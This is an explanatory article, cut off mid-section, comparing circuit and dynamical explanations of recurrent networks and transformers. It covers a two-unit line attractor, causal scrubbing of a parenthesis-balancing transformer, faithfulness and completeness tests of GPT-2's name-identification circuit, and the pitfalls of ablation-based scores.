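# How to judge whether a dynamical or a circuit explanation of a sequence model is more predictive and complete

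## Two ways to explain a trained sequence model, and four ways to score an explanation

A sequence model is a neural network that takes a series of inputs, such as the words of a sentence, and predicts an output. The two main designs are recurrent networks and transformers. A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step it combines the hidden state with the new input to produce the next hidden state, so this single vector has to hold everything the network retains of the past. A transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, instead keeps a vector for every position in the sequence and passes them all through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately.

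Training adjusts a network's weights (the strengths of its connections) until its outputs are right. Nobody writes down the method the trained network ends up using, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work it out afterwards. Some give a circuit explanation, which names the parts that matter, what each one computes, and how they connect. Others give a dynamical explanation, which describes how the hidden state moves, where it comes to rest, and how fast it drifts.

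Researchers developed circuit and dynamical explanations on different kinds of network. Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023), in *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, remarked that circuit work had been limited to networks without a recurrent state. For recurrent networks, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025), a common approach is to find the states where the network rests and study the motion around them, though some recent work examines the underlying connections. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that the choice between neurons, circuits and dynamics is itself a hypothesis, which researchers should test rather than let their favourite tool decide. Testing it requires a way to score explanations.

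### Components and circuits

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can isolate and alter: a neuron, an attention head, a single connection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a piece of the network's computational graph, where the nodes are components (or the features they represent) and the edges are the flow of information between them. Transformers suit this kind of analysis because each head and each feed-forward block adds its output to a running total, so a researcher can ask what the total would have been without a given output.

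The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studies GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". In the circuit that produces this answer, one group of attention heads detects that "John" occurs twice, a second group passes this information to the end of the sentence, and a third group, the name mover heads, attends to the remaining name and copies it.

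The evidence came from activation patching, or copying internal activity from a run on one input into a run on another. Here the copied activity came from a run on the same sentence with random names. If patching a head sharply lowered the model's preference for the right name, the researchers treated that head as a candidate and ran further tests of its supposed job. When they fed names directly through the copying part of each name mover head, the right name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

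### States, fixed points and eigenvalues

A hidden state of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. With 128 numbers, it is a point in a 128-dimensional space. Nobody can draw that space, but distance and direction work the same way in it. The point moves as the network runs.

A fixed point is a state that the network's update leaves unchanged. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that the network returns to from nearby states. Hopfield networks are the classic example of a network with attractors. According to *Beyond the Maximum Storage Capacity Limit in Hopfield Recurrent Neural Networks*, each attractor serves as a stored pattern, and a network started from a stimulus eventually settles into the memory that the stimulus evokes, or sometimes into a cycle of several states.

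What happens close to a fixed point is a matter of small nudges. Move one number of the state slightly, and the speed of every number changes by some amount. The Jacobian is the table of those amounts, with one row for each speed and one column for each number nudged. Most nudges change direction as time passes, but along certain special directions a nudge only grows or shrinks. Mathematicians call these directions the eigenvectors of the Jacobian and the rate of growth the eigenvalue. A nudge of size s along a direction with eigenvalue λ has size s·e^(λt) after a time t. So a negative eigenvalue means that the network forgets the nudge, a positive one means that the nudge grows, and zero means that it stays. (If the network runs in discrete steps, the eigenvalue is the factor by which each step multiplies the nudge, and the dividing line is 1 instead of 0. Eigenvalues can also be complex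 numbers; the nudge then rotates, by an angle that one reads off the eigenvalue.)

### One small network, explained twice

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, open with a network of two units, which they built by hand and which anyone can solve on paper. Its state x = (x1, x2) follows

dx/dt = −x + max(0, Wx + b), with W = [0, −1; −1, 0] and b = [1; 1],

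or, written out,

dx1/dt = −x1 + max(0, 1 − x2)
dx2/dt = −x2 + max(0, 1 − x1).

Each unit's activity leaks away at rate 1. Each unit also receives a constant drive of 1, minus the other unit's activity, and the max keeps this difference from going below zero. The network's state holds a running tally of one kind of input against another, up to a limit. Inputs of the first kind move the state one way, inputs of the second kind move it back, and the output is the difference x1 − x2.

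In the circuit explanation of this memory, two units inhibit each other. High activity in unit 1 suppresses unit 2, so unit 1 can stay active and the imbalance between them sustains itself.

In the dynamical account, as long as both activities are below 1, the max has no effect and both equations have the same right-hand side, 1 − x1 − x2. This is zero wherever x1 + x2 = 1, so the whole segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) consists of fixed points. All four entries of the Jacobian are −1. Multiplying it by (1, −1), the direction along the segment, gives (0, 0), so the eigenvalue is 0. Multiplying it by (1, 1), which points across the segment, gives (−2, −2), so the eigenvalue is −2. States off the segment therefore return to it and stay where they land. Ságodi and colleagues call such a set a continuous attractor, and this one is a line attractor.

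The first intervention cuts the connection from unit 2 to unit 1, so the upper right entry of W becomes 0. The circuit account predicts the outcome with almost no calculation, because unit 1 has lost its only inhibitory input. Its equation becomes dx1/dt = 1 − x1, so x1 goes to 1 from any starting value, the drive to unit 2 falls to 1 − 1 = 0, and x2 decays to 0. Every state therefore ends at (1, 0). After five units of time, a network that held (0.7, 0.3) is at about (0.998, 0.012), and one that held (0.2, 0.8) is at about (0.995, 0.032). The difference between the two states encoded the memory, so almost all of the memory is lost.

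Next, suppose we push the state without changing the wiring. The dynamical account predicts the result, while the description "each inhibits the other" gives none of the numbers that follow. From (0.7, 0.3), a push of (0.1, −0.1) runs along the line and persists, so the state stays at (0.8, 0.2) and the output is wrong from then on. A push of (0.1, 0.1) runs across the line and decays at rate 2, with 14% of it left after one unit of time and 2% after two. A push of 0.2 on unit 1 alone is the sum of those two pushes, so half of it survives and the state again ends at (0.8, 0.2).

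The circuit account, stated in words, does not even imply the memory. If the inhibition has strength w instead of 1, the account is still true, but the eigenvalues become w − 1 for the difference between the units and −1 − w for their sum. The difference therefore holds its value only when w = 1.

| Strength of inhibition, w | Eigenvalue for the difference | Eigenvalue for the sum | Fate of a stored difference |
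|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | −1.9 | It fades; the state ends at (0.53, 0.53) |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | The network keeps it |
| 1.1 | +0.1 | −2.1 | It grows; the state ends at (1, 0) or (0, 1) |

Only one value of w gives a memory for a graded quantity. On either side of it there is a network that forgets everything, or a switch that remembers one bit. Ságodi and colleagues also let all four weights vary at random by small amounts. Three times in four a single stable state remained, one time in four there were two, and an intact line had probability zero. (The recurrent networks they trained on memory tasks have slow manifolds instead, curves along which the state drifts slowly.)

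The dynamical account has the opposite gap. If two parallel connections, each half as strong, replace the connection from unit 2 to unit 1, the equation, the line and both eigenvalues stay the same. But cutting one of the two connections makes the state drift to (1, 0) with a slowest rate of about 0.29, whereas cutting the single connection in the original network makes it drift there at a rate of about 1. The two networks can't be told apart from the description of the line.

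A proper circuit account would include the connection strengths, which would make it the equation itself, from which the line and its eigenvalues follow. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* makes this point about the small hand-built circuits of neuroscience, whose wiring is simple enough that one can derive the dynamics from it, and then the effect of changing the wiring. The paper also notes that these models produce less varied responses than real cortex. In a trained network with hundreds of units, deriving the dynamics from the wiring is rarely this simple.

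A circuit explanation sometimes implies a dynamical prediction that can be tested. Karuvally and colleagues proposed a circuit for recurrent networks that must store several inputs and combine them later. In this circuit, blocks of the hidden state pass their contents along a line while the last block computes the next value. The circuit implies a particular set of eigenvalues, which they compared with those of the trained weights on four tasks, over 20 random seeds. In networks with 128 hidden units, trained without a penalty on large weights, the average error in the eigenvalues' angle was between 0.0005 and 0.0055, and test accuracy was at least 98%. On one task with 64 units, they could not make the comparison because the trained weights had a lower rank than the circuit requires, although the network was 97% accurate. The prediction mostly held, which is better evidence for the circuit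 than a diagram alone would have been.

### Predictive and complete

People who call an explanation good may mean that it is predictive or that it is complete. An explanation is predictive if it correctly forecasts behaviour in cases not used to build it. It is complete if it includes everything the behaviour depends on. These two properties don't necessarily go together.

*Interpretability in the Wild* gives a toy example of an explanation that is predictive but incomplete. A network has two identical circuits, C1 and C2, that run in parallel, and an OR operation combines their outputs. Suppose a researcher finds only C1. The resulting explanation predicts the network's output on every input but leaves out half of the mechanism. The omission becomes apparent only when someone knocks out C1 and the network's output doesn't change.

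Something similar happened in GPT-2. When the researchers knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, and other heads that had done little of this work before took over. The study therefore measures both faithfulness and completeness. Let F be the average margin by which a network prefers the right name over the wrong one, M the whole model, and C the circuit running with everything else knocked out. The circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. This gap was 0.46, compared with a margin of 3.56 for the whole model, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. The circuit is complete if it and the model still perform similarly when the same components are removed from both, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K of components in the circuit.

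There are too many sets K to try them all. Random sets and sets made up of one whole class of heads gave small gaps, which suggested the circuit was complete, but a search that built up a set to make the gap as large as possible reached 3.09, nearly the whole original margin. A cruder circuit that left out the backup heads was easier to expose as incomplete. Faithfulness alone would still have favored this worse explanation, because its gap from the full model was smaller, at 0.1.

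An explanation can also be complete and predict nothing. If the circuit is defined as the entire network, both gaps are zero for every K, but the only way to predict new behaviour is to run the network. To rule this out, *Interpretability in the Wild* adds a third criterion, minimality, which requires every component to make a real difference when at least one set of other components is disabled. A milder example is the statement that two units inhibit each other. It covers all of the small memory's components and connections, but nobody could tell from it whether a stored 0.7 will still be there in an hour.

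### Four scores

The oldest way to score a circuit is by ablation, which means removing a component or replacing its activity. One scrambles everything that is irrelevant according to the explanation and measures how much of the performance remains. "Loss recovered" expresses the result as a share of the gap in loss between a scrambled network and the intact one. Barez and colleagues define sufficiency as the performance with only the named components left, divided by the intact performance, and necessity as the fraction of performance lost when only those components are removed. In the OR network, C1 has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0.

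Another score compares an explanation's predictions with the model's behaviour on longer or unfamiliar sequences. It doesn't require changing the model's internals, and it works for any explanation specific enough to predict an output. The GPT-2 circuit provides a small example. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the one that occurs twice, then repeating both names should cause more errors. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23% of such sentences, against 0.7% normally. In control sentences of the same length, which instead mentioned the already repeated name a third time, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit.

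One can also score an explanation by how well it predicts the effect of a perturbation, a deliberate change to the hidden state or weights. The explanation has to give the direction, size and duration of the effect in advance, as the eigenvalues 0 and −2 did above. The experimenter then compares this prediction with what the network does.

Finally, description length is the number of bits needed to state the explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained. Calling the whole network a circuit scores badly because listing every weight takes many bits. A very short explanation also scores badly if it leaves most of the behaviour to be written out case by case. Surprise accounting is one way to calculate the total.

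### Why the scores can disagree

Each score tests an explanation in a different set of situations, and an explanation can be right in one set and wrong in another. For example, we could explain the two-unit memory with an inhibition of 0.99 as a perfect line attractor. This explanation predicts that the network keeps all of a stored difference. The network keeps 99% over a delay of one unit of time, but only 37% over 100 units. Pushes across the line die away at rate 1.99 instead of 2, a difference few experiments would detect. The circuit account also barely changes, since cutting the connection to unit 1 sends every state to (1, 0.01) instead of (1, 0).

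The inputs matter similarly in trained transformers. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took circuits found on one phrasing of the GPT-2 name task and scored them on other phrasings. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes a similar risk for any simplified model of a network, which may match the original on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere.

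Behaviour alone can fail to separate explanations that ablation separates easily. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether the number of ones seen so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries the answer. They replaced the activity of those units with their activity from a run on another sequence and checked whether the output changed to match that run. To reach a success rate above 90%, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. For any of these networks, a two-unit and a four-unit explanation would score the same if judged only on predicting outputs.

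They also constructed a recurrent network and a chain without recurrence whose outputs have identical probabilities at the moment of response. Trials that only set the input and read that output cannot distinguish the two, however many are run. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

Ablation is also hard to interpret because the rest of the network reacts to it. Hu and colleagues compare the way other heads take over to findings from neuroscience. When experimenters briefly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird stops singing at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers. In mice preparing a movement during a delay, briefly silencing the motor-planning area in one hemisphere displaces the activity there, but it soon returns to its course. If experimenters silence both hemispheres, the activity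 does not return before the delay ends. A score based on permanent removal can therefore rank a component quite differently from one based on a brief disturbance, and both measurements can be correct.

"Performance kept" can also exceed 100%. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 79 attention heads retained about 60% of the language model's margin in favor of the right label. An enlarged circuit of 189 heads, run alone, did better than the intact model, scoring 0.89 against 0.55 on one kind of label. A circuit that outperforms the full model presumably omits something that lowers the model's performance, and a complete explanation would have to include that too.

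Description length can conflict with any of the other scores. For the memory with an inhibition of 0.99, "a perfect line attractor" is the shorter explanation. Stating the inhibition strength to two decimal places takes about seven more bits, but it corrects the failed forecast at 100 units of time. If the test contains only short delays, those extra bits barely improve the forecasts, and the shorter, slightly false explanation scores better.

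## A parenthesis checker: how much performance survives when parts are replaced

A string of parentheses is balanced if each opening parenthesis pairs with a later closing one, with none left over, so (()) is balanced but )( isn't. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a small transformer to tell balanced strings from unbalanced ones. It then used the network to try out a way of scoring circuit explanations, which it presented in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022).

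The network has three layers with two attention heads in each, and it reads up to 40 parentheses with a marker in front. Attention runs in both directions, so a position can draw on characters to its right as well as to its left. The verdict comes from the vector at the marker. After training on 100,000 labelled sequences, the network classifies 99.99% of random ones correctly, with an average loss of 0.0003. (The loss on a sequence is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. It is 0 for full confidence in the right answer, 0.69 for a coin toss, and very large for a confident mistake.)

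A person could check a string by walking along it and keeping count of the nesting depth. Redwood's researchers had taken the network apart in earlier work and concluded that it does something close to this, but from right to left and with proportions instead of counts. Let p_i be the share of opening parentheses among all the characters from position i to the end. A string balances if it passes two tests:

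- the equal-count test: p_1 = 0.5, so the whole string has as many opening as closing parentheses;
- the running test: p_i ≤ 0.5 at every position, so opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones as one reads from the right.

In the string `())(()`, the running proportion of open parentheses, counted from right to left, is 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/2. The last value, p_1, is 1/2, so the string has as many open parentheses as close ones. But it doesn't balance, because the proportion at the fourth position is 2/3, which is above 1/2.

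The researchers also proposed roles for the model's parts. They number heads by layer and position within the layer, starting from 0. Head 0.0 spreads its attention roughly evenly over its own position and everything to the right, which gives it p_i. The feed-forward blocks turn the proportions into yes-or-no answers. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the equal-count test to the marker, along with whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. Head 2.1 checks every position for a failure of the running test.

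A first look at the heads' outputs did not quite support this explanation. Head 2.0 should push the verdict towards "balanced" on strings like `)(()`, which fail only the running test, but it pushed towards "unbalanced" on about half of them.

### Swapping everything that shouldn't matter

An explanation of this kind implies that certain changes to the network are harmless. If head 2.1 reports the result of the running test and nothing else, its output on one failing string should do just as well on any other failing string. Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps at once and measures how much performance is left. It goes like this:

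1. Write the explanation as a graph in which each node computes something definite, such as "are the counts equal?".
2. Match each node to a part of the network. The explanation treats every part without a match as irrelevant.
3. Pick a reference input. Working back from the output, replace the activation of each matched part with its activation on a random other input that has the same value at that node. Give the unmatched parts their activations on a random input, with no conditions.
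4. Compute the loss against the right answer for the reference input. Repeat for many reference inputs and take the average.

Suppose the reference is)((), which starts with an opening parenthesis, has equal counts and fails the running test. Head 1.0 might then get its activation from (()), head 2.0 from)( and head 2.1 from a string of two opening parentheses. Everything else might run on three closing ones. The network never sees the reference string, but if the explanation is right it should still answer "unbalanced". (Causal abstraction, a related method, also changes values inside the explanation and checks that the network changes with it.)

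A more detailed explanation allows more swaps, because the procedure is also applied to earlier steps of the computation. If the explanation also claims that head 2.0 gets its information from head 0.0 at the first position, then the inputs to head 2.0 come from several strings as well. For the most detailed explanation of the parenthesis checker, a single run could combine 51 strings.

Redwood replaced the irrelevant activations with activations from other inputs, rather than setting them to zero or to their average as many earlier studies did. Redwood argues that zeroing or averaging tests a slightly different network. Suppose a network with three modules was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts during training. The network normally uses modules 1 and 2, but it has learned to use module 3 when module 2 outputs zero. If module 2's average is zero, setting it to that average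 makes the network use module 3, so module 2 looks useless. If module 2's activation comes from another input instead, the network uses the wrong information and does badly. Swapping activations between inputs keeps them in their usual range and breaks only their connection to the current input.

Causal scrubbing only allows swaps between runs whose values match exactly, which is harmless for yes-or-no features but awkward for graded ones. If the two-unit memory holds 0.7 in one run, hardly any other run will hold exactly 0.7, and a run that holds 0.69 can't be swapped in. Redwood experimented with a looser version that gives different swaps different weights, but left several conceptual problems unsolved. Until someone solves them, the method is poorly suited to testing claims about a state that drifts or decays.

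### What the checker scored

To turn the scrubbed loss into a score, Redwood placed it between two reference points. The intact loss is that of the untouched network. For the scrambled loss, the researchers shuffled the network's outputs among the strings, so that outputs and right answers had nothing to do with each other. Then

loss recovered = (scrambled loss − scrubbed loss) / (scrambled loss − intact loss).

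The scrambled loss was 4.30. When the researchers scrubbed the network according to their simplest hypothesis, the loss was 0.52, so the loss recovered was (4.30 − 0.52) / (4.30 − 0.0003) = 88%. They then corrected the hypothesis and made it more specific.

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: heads 1.0 and 2.0 report equal counts, head 2.1 reports the running test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
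| B: as A, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| C: as B, and heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely on the proportion from head 0.0 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| D: as B, and head 2.1 reads a separate test result at every position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| E: as D, with the proportion adjusted to head 0.0's real attention | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| F: C and E together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

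Version B is unambiguously better than version A. But as the researchers point out, if they had stopped at A, they could not have told from the 88% figure that anything was missing. Most strings with equal counts in the data get the same verdict under both versions, so a test that swaps strings at random rarely catches the difference.

A similar caution applies to C. To test whether head 0.0 matters, the researchers took its output on these routes from an arbitrary string and still recovered 84%. Specifying the right source of the information therefore raises the recovered share by about four percentage points.

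D scores badly because one bad position is enough to trigger head 2.1, and under D the head's input at every position comes from a different string. If the hypothesis is slightly wrong about what counts as a bad position, at least one of up to 40 draws is likely to trigger the head wrongly. The loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61. Hypothesis E adjusts the proportion to allow for head 0.0 also attending slightly to characters on its left. The adjusted proportion gives the same final verdict on every string, so no test of the explanation's answers could tell D from E, but E is closer to the values inside the network and recovers seven points more.

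The score can also rise when a hypothesis becomes more specific, although it shouldn't unless the change also corrects something. When the researchers added claims to D about how the feed-forward blocks compute each result, the loss recovered rose from 77% to 84%. They attribute the rise to a side effect of the swaps. If two activations normally vary together, drawing them from separate strings makes their sum vary less, which can help performance whether or not the explanation is true.

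About 26% of the strings balance, so a program that ignored its input and always put the chance of balance at 26% would have a loss of 0.573. D, E and F all do worse than that. The scrambled loss is as high as 4.30 only because the network is so confident that shuffling its answers produces very large losses. If the constant guess were the zero point of the scale, B would score 48% instead of 93%, and F would score −113% instead of 72%.

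Redwood's researchers acknowledged the problem. They had chosen the scrambled network because they wanted to explain the guesses the network actually makes, and they replied that scrubbing adds errors without making the network less confident, which greatly increases the loss. The accuracies partly support them, since the network is right 82% of the time under F, whereas always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. So F captures something, but "72% of the performance" is a misleading measure of how much.

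Redwood also scrubbed a two-layer language model that does induction, meaning that if A was followed by B earlier in a text, the model predicts B when A appears again. The standard account of how attention heads do this recovered 35%. The figure rose to 86% after the researchers let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and let information take several extra routes. The score evidently helped them find that the standard account was too simple.

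Some months later, one author wrote in a comment that he was confused about what such numbers mean. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%. A lower score might mean that the explanation was good enough or too incomplete to be useful, depending on its purpose. He suggested judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. Redwood stopped working on interpretability soon afterwards, partly because of these results. Other people have had better results on small networks, and one researcher reported that an existing explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic held up quite well under scrubbing.

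### A faithful circuit with parts missing

*Interpretability in the Wild* uses a different set of tests for the name circuit in GPT-2 small. It replaces the activation of each head outside the circuit with that head's average over sentences that have the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is which but keeps the information that a name should come next.

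The circuit, C, consists of 26 of the model's 144 heads. It is faithful to the extent that it preserves F, the model's average margin in favour of the right name, and it kept 87% of that margin. It is minimal if for every component v there is some set K of other components for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large. Every component made a difference of at least 1% of the model's margin for some choice of K, but that is a low threshold, and some heads barely exceed it.

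Completeness requires the circuit and the whole model M to perform similarly when the same components K are removed from both. Let K be the name mover heads. Removing them lowers the model's margin of 3.56 by only 5%, so F(M without K) is about 3.4. If the circuit includes the name movers but not the backup heads, removing K leaves it with no heads to copy the name. Its margin should then fall to near zero, making the gap nearly as large as the original margin. The same circuit can still be perfectly faithful when the name movers are in place.

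The researchers added eight backup heads to the circuit. Before the knockout, only four behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favored the wrong name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. What a head does therefore depends on which other heads are working, and a diagram with one label per head can't show this. The researchers suspect that GPT-2 developed the backup heads because it was trained with dropout, as in Redwood's hypothetical network with three modules.

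Even with the backups, the circuit did about as badly as a cruder circuit without them on the worst sets K that a deliberate search found. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody has explained why they do so much damage.

The circuit also depends on the feed-forward blocks, which the explanation omits. The researchers left all of them running throughout. When they disabled every feed-forward block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. So the 87% describes 26 heads working with all the feed-forward blocks.

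An explanation can even score higher when it leaves out a component. Two heads in GPT-2, the negative name movers, lower the model's preference for the right name, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is wrong. An explanation without them makes the remaining heads look more effective than they are. Redwood's researchers cite these heads as an example of how an incomplete explanation can also pass causal scrubbing. They also applied causal scrubbing to the name circuit itself, and one of them called the results mediocre.

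### The same circuit under different replacements

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined how far the 87% figure depends on the choice of replacement by varying the test while keeping the name circuit fixed. They also compared seven published studies and found that no two had tested their components in the same way.

One choice is whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node replaces a head's output for every later part of the model that uses it, while ablating an edge replaces it for only one of those parts. The name circuit is a claim about edges, but the original study tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores rose substantially. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with those from another sentence rather than with averages, and when they ablated a head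 at every position rather than only at the positions that the circuit leaves out. The combination that best matches the original claim, ablating edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

The order of the arithmetic also matters. Suppose the full model's margin in favor of the right name is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Averaging the margins first and then dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Miller and colleagues divided first, whereas the original study averaged first, and they got substantially higher scores. They found scores in the tens of thousands of percent on some single sentences, as one would expect when the model's margin is close to zero and the circuit's is not.

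Some of this spread comes from the circuit as well as the arithmetic. Scores were consistently higher for one order of the sentence's two opening names than for the other, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit that does too well on some sentences and too badly on others can have a good average without matching the model on many of them. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

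They argue that choosing an ablation is part of defining what the circuit should explain. Replacing activations with zeros is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all, while replacing them with averages is appropriate if we assume the model will produce a name and want to know how it picks one.

This distinction matters for the name task. GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of the original sentences, but it gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task to study the model's mistakes, reports an accuracy of about 80%. That figure presumably counts as errors the sentences where the model's first choice is neither name. A circuit that explains how the model ranks the two names may not explain those errors.

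A tiny transformer built with Tracr, a tool that translates a program into a transformer's weights, is a clearer example because its algorithm is known. At each position, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x", which is similar to what head 0.0 does with parentheses. One connection from the input to an attention head carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activity with that from another input therefore changes nothing, so by this test the connection isn't part of the circuit. But replacing it with zeros makes the network lose track of position, so by that test the connection is part of the circuit.

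An earlier comparison of three automatic methods for finding circuits counted such connections as part of the correct answer, although the methods swapped in activity from other inputs, and none of them fully matched it. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the methods and the correct answer, and applied every method to edges, all three found the circuit perfectly.

A precise claim determines some of the choices in an ablation, and the rest have to be stated with the score, so ablation scores need not be arbitrary. Comparisons between explanations also depend on these choices, so an explanation that scores 87% under one ablation can't be ranked against one that scores 93% under another.

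### Wrong explanations with perfect scores

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on small hand-made programs, where the right explanation is known in advance. In the first experiment, a program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers scrubbed it under each of the 24 possible claims about that order. The correct claim had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers, and the loss rose as the claims got more of the order wrong.

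Then they built a program that has to add a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1. The program adds them correctly and then adds 2 to the total by mistake, so it is always off by 2. The false explanation claims that the last number has no effect. Scrubbing therefore replaces it at random:

- in half of the cases the replacement is the same number, and the error stays at 2;
- in a quarter, −1 replaces 1, which cancels the program's mistake and leaves an error of 0;
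- in a quarter, 1 replaces −1, and the error grows to 4.

The average is still 2. With shuffled answers the error is 6, so the loss recovered is (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%, even though the explanation is wrong about what the program computes.

Another of the examples is less convincing. The right answer is whether two bits differ, but the program returns the first bit, and the proposed explanation is that it returns the second. Scrubbing leaves the average error at 0.5, which the researchers count as full recovery. But shuffled answers also have an error of 0.5, so the formula for loss recovered gives 0/0. The program was no better than chance, so there was no performance to explain.

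Both examples rely on a program that makes many mistakes, because only then can some swaps improve its performance enough to offset the harm done by others. The parenthesis checker has a loss of only 0.0003, which leaves almost no room for this, though there is more room in the name task.

The simplest remedy is to look at individual inputs. In the adding program, the error changes by 2 in half the cases, so the average size of the change is 1, even though the average change is 0. Redwood's researchers had already started to examine losses this way. A critic commenting on the post wanted to go further and compare the scrubbed network's outputs directly with the intact network's, without involving the right answers. The reply was that this would penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise inside the network, which may have nothing to do with why the network succeeds. The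 critic answered that what looks like noise on familiar data might determine how the network behaves on new data, which is the stronger argument if an explanation is supposed to be predictive.

Another proposal was to let an opponent choose among the swaps that the explanation permits and score it by the worst result. One of the post's authors agreed that this would expose the false explanations in their examples, though it would give a less informative measure of how wrong an explanation is. The search for the worst K in GPT-2 works on the same principle, and the name circuit did worse on it than on any other test.

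Some errors go undetected whichever swaps we choose. If two features always occur together in the data, an explanation can name the wrong one without lowering its score. If an explanation represents sorting a list as a single node, it can score perfectly whichever sorting algorithm the model uses. Testing for a particular algorithm requires a separate node for each of its steps.

One participant in the discussion proposed a more modest reading of causal scrubbing, in which the method works out a strong prediction of the explanation, that performance will survive all these swaps. A false explanation can make a true prediction, so a high score means only that the explanation has survived one demanding test. A low score is still evidence against it.

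### Statistical tests and a common benchmark

None of these scores has an obvious threshold for passing. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything superfluous. Of the six published circuits tested, those built into a model by hand came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria only to varying degrees. This suggests that the tests are sound, and that either the discovered circuits are flawed or trained networks don't always keep each behaviour in a small, separate part.

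*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which lets researchers compare methods, including those that produce circuits, on the same tests. The results confirmed the value of attribution methods, which estimate how much each component contributes to an output. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-describe a model's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of them active at once, did worse than expected at locating variables that researchers already knew to be in the model. With shared tests, two methods no longer get different scores just because their inventors ablated differently. But the benchmark can't determine which ablation is the right one to use, and a method that scores best under one could lose under another.

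Agreement with a published circuit is an even weaker standard now that language models can do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name circuit, including specific head numbers, and refers to the published work and its replications. The answer wrongly credits the circuit to Anthropic. It also says that one group of heads directly lowers the wrong name's score, but in the published account those heads steer the name movers' attention away from that name. A grader who counted matching heads would give credit for recall and might miss the error about the mechanism. An experiment on the connection between the two groups of heads would reveal that error.

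*Failure by Interference* examines why much larger language models, with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters, still make mistakes when balancing parentheses. Many attention heads and individual neurons in these models make their own predictions. Some of these components are right across a wide range of inputs, others regularly promote the wrong character, and the model fails when the unreliable ones dominate. A circuit made up of only the reliable components could reach more than 100% of the full model's performance, but it would not predict any of the model's errors.

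## Networks that remember a number: predicting errors over longer delays

A network that holds an angle accurately for 256 steps may have lost it by step 2,000, and we can't tell from its training error whether this will happen. Ságodi and colleagues tried to predict it from how the hidden state moves.

They trained recurrent networks on two main tasks. In the first, a network receives an angular velocity at each of 256 steps and outputs the sine and cosine of its current heading. In the second, it receives a target's position on a circle and, after a delay of 50 to 400 steps, a cue to output that position. They used simple recurrent networks with three activation functions, as well as LSTMs and GRUs, whose gates control what the hidden state keeps. They trained ten networks of each design at each of three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units, or half as many for the LSTMs) and added noise to the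 hidden state during training.

The ideal solution to either task is a ring of fixed points, one for every angle. Training never produces exactly that.

### Why an exact line breaks and a slow manifold survives

The two-unit memory has a line of fixed points only because both units stop changing under the same condition, x1 + x2 = 1.

Suppose we now change all four weights by 0.01 or 0.02, so that the conditions become

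1.01·x1 + 0.98·x2 = 1 for unit 1
0.99·x1 + 1.02·x2 = 1 for unit 2.

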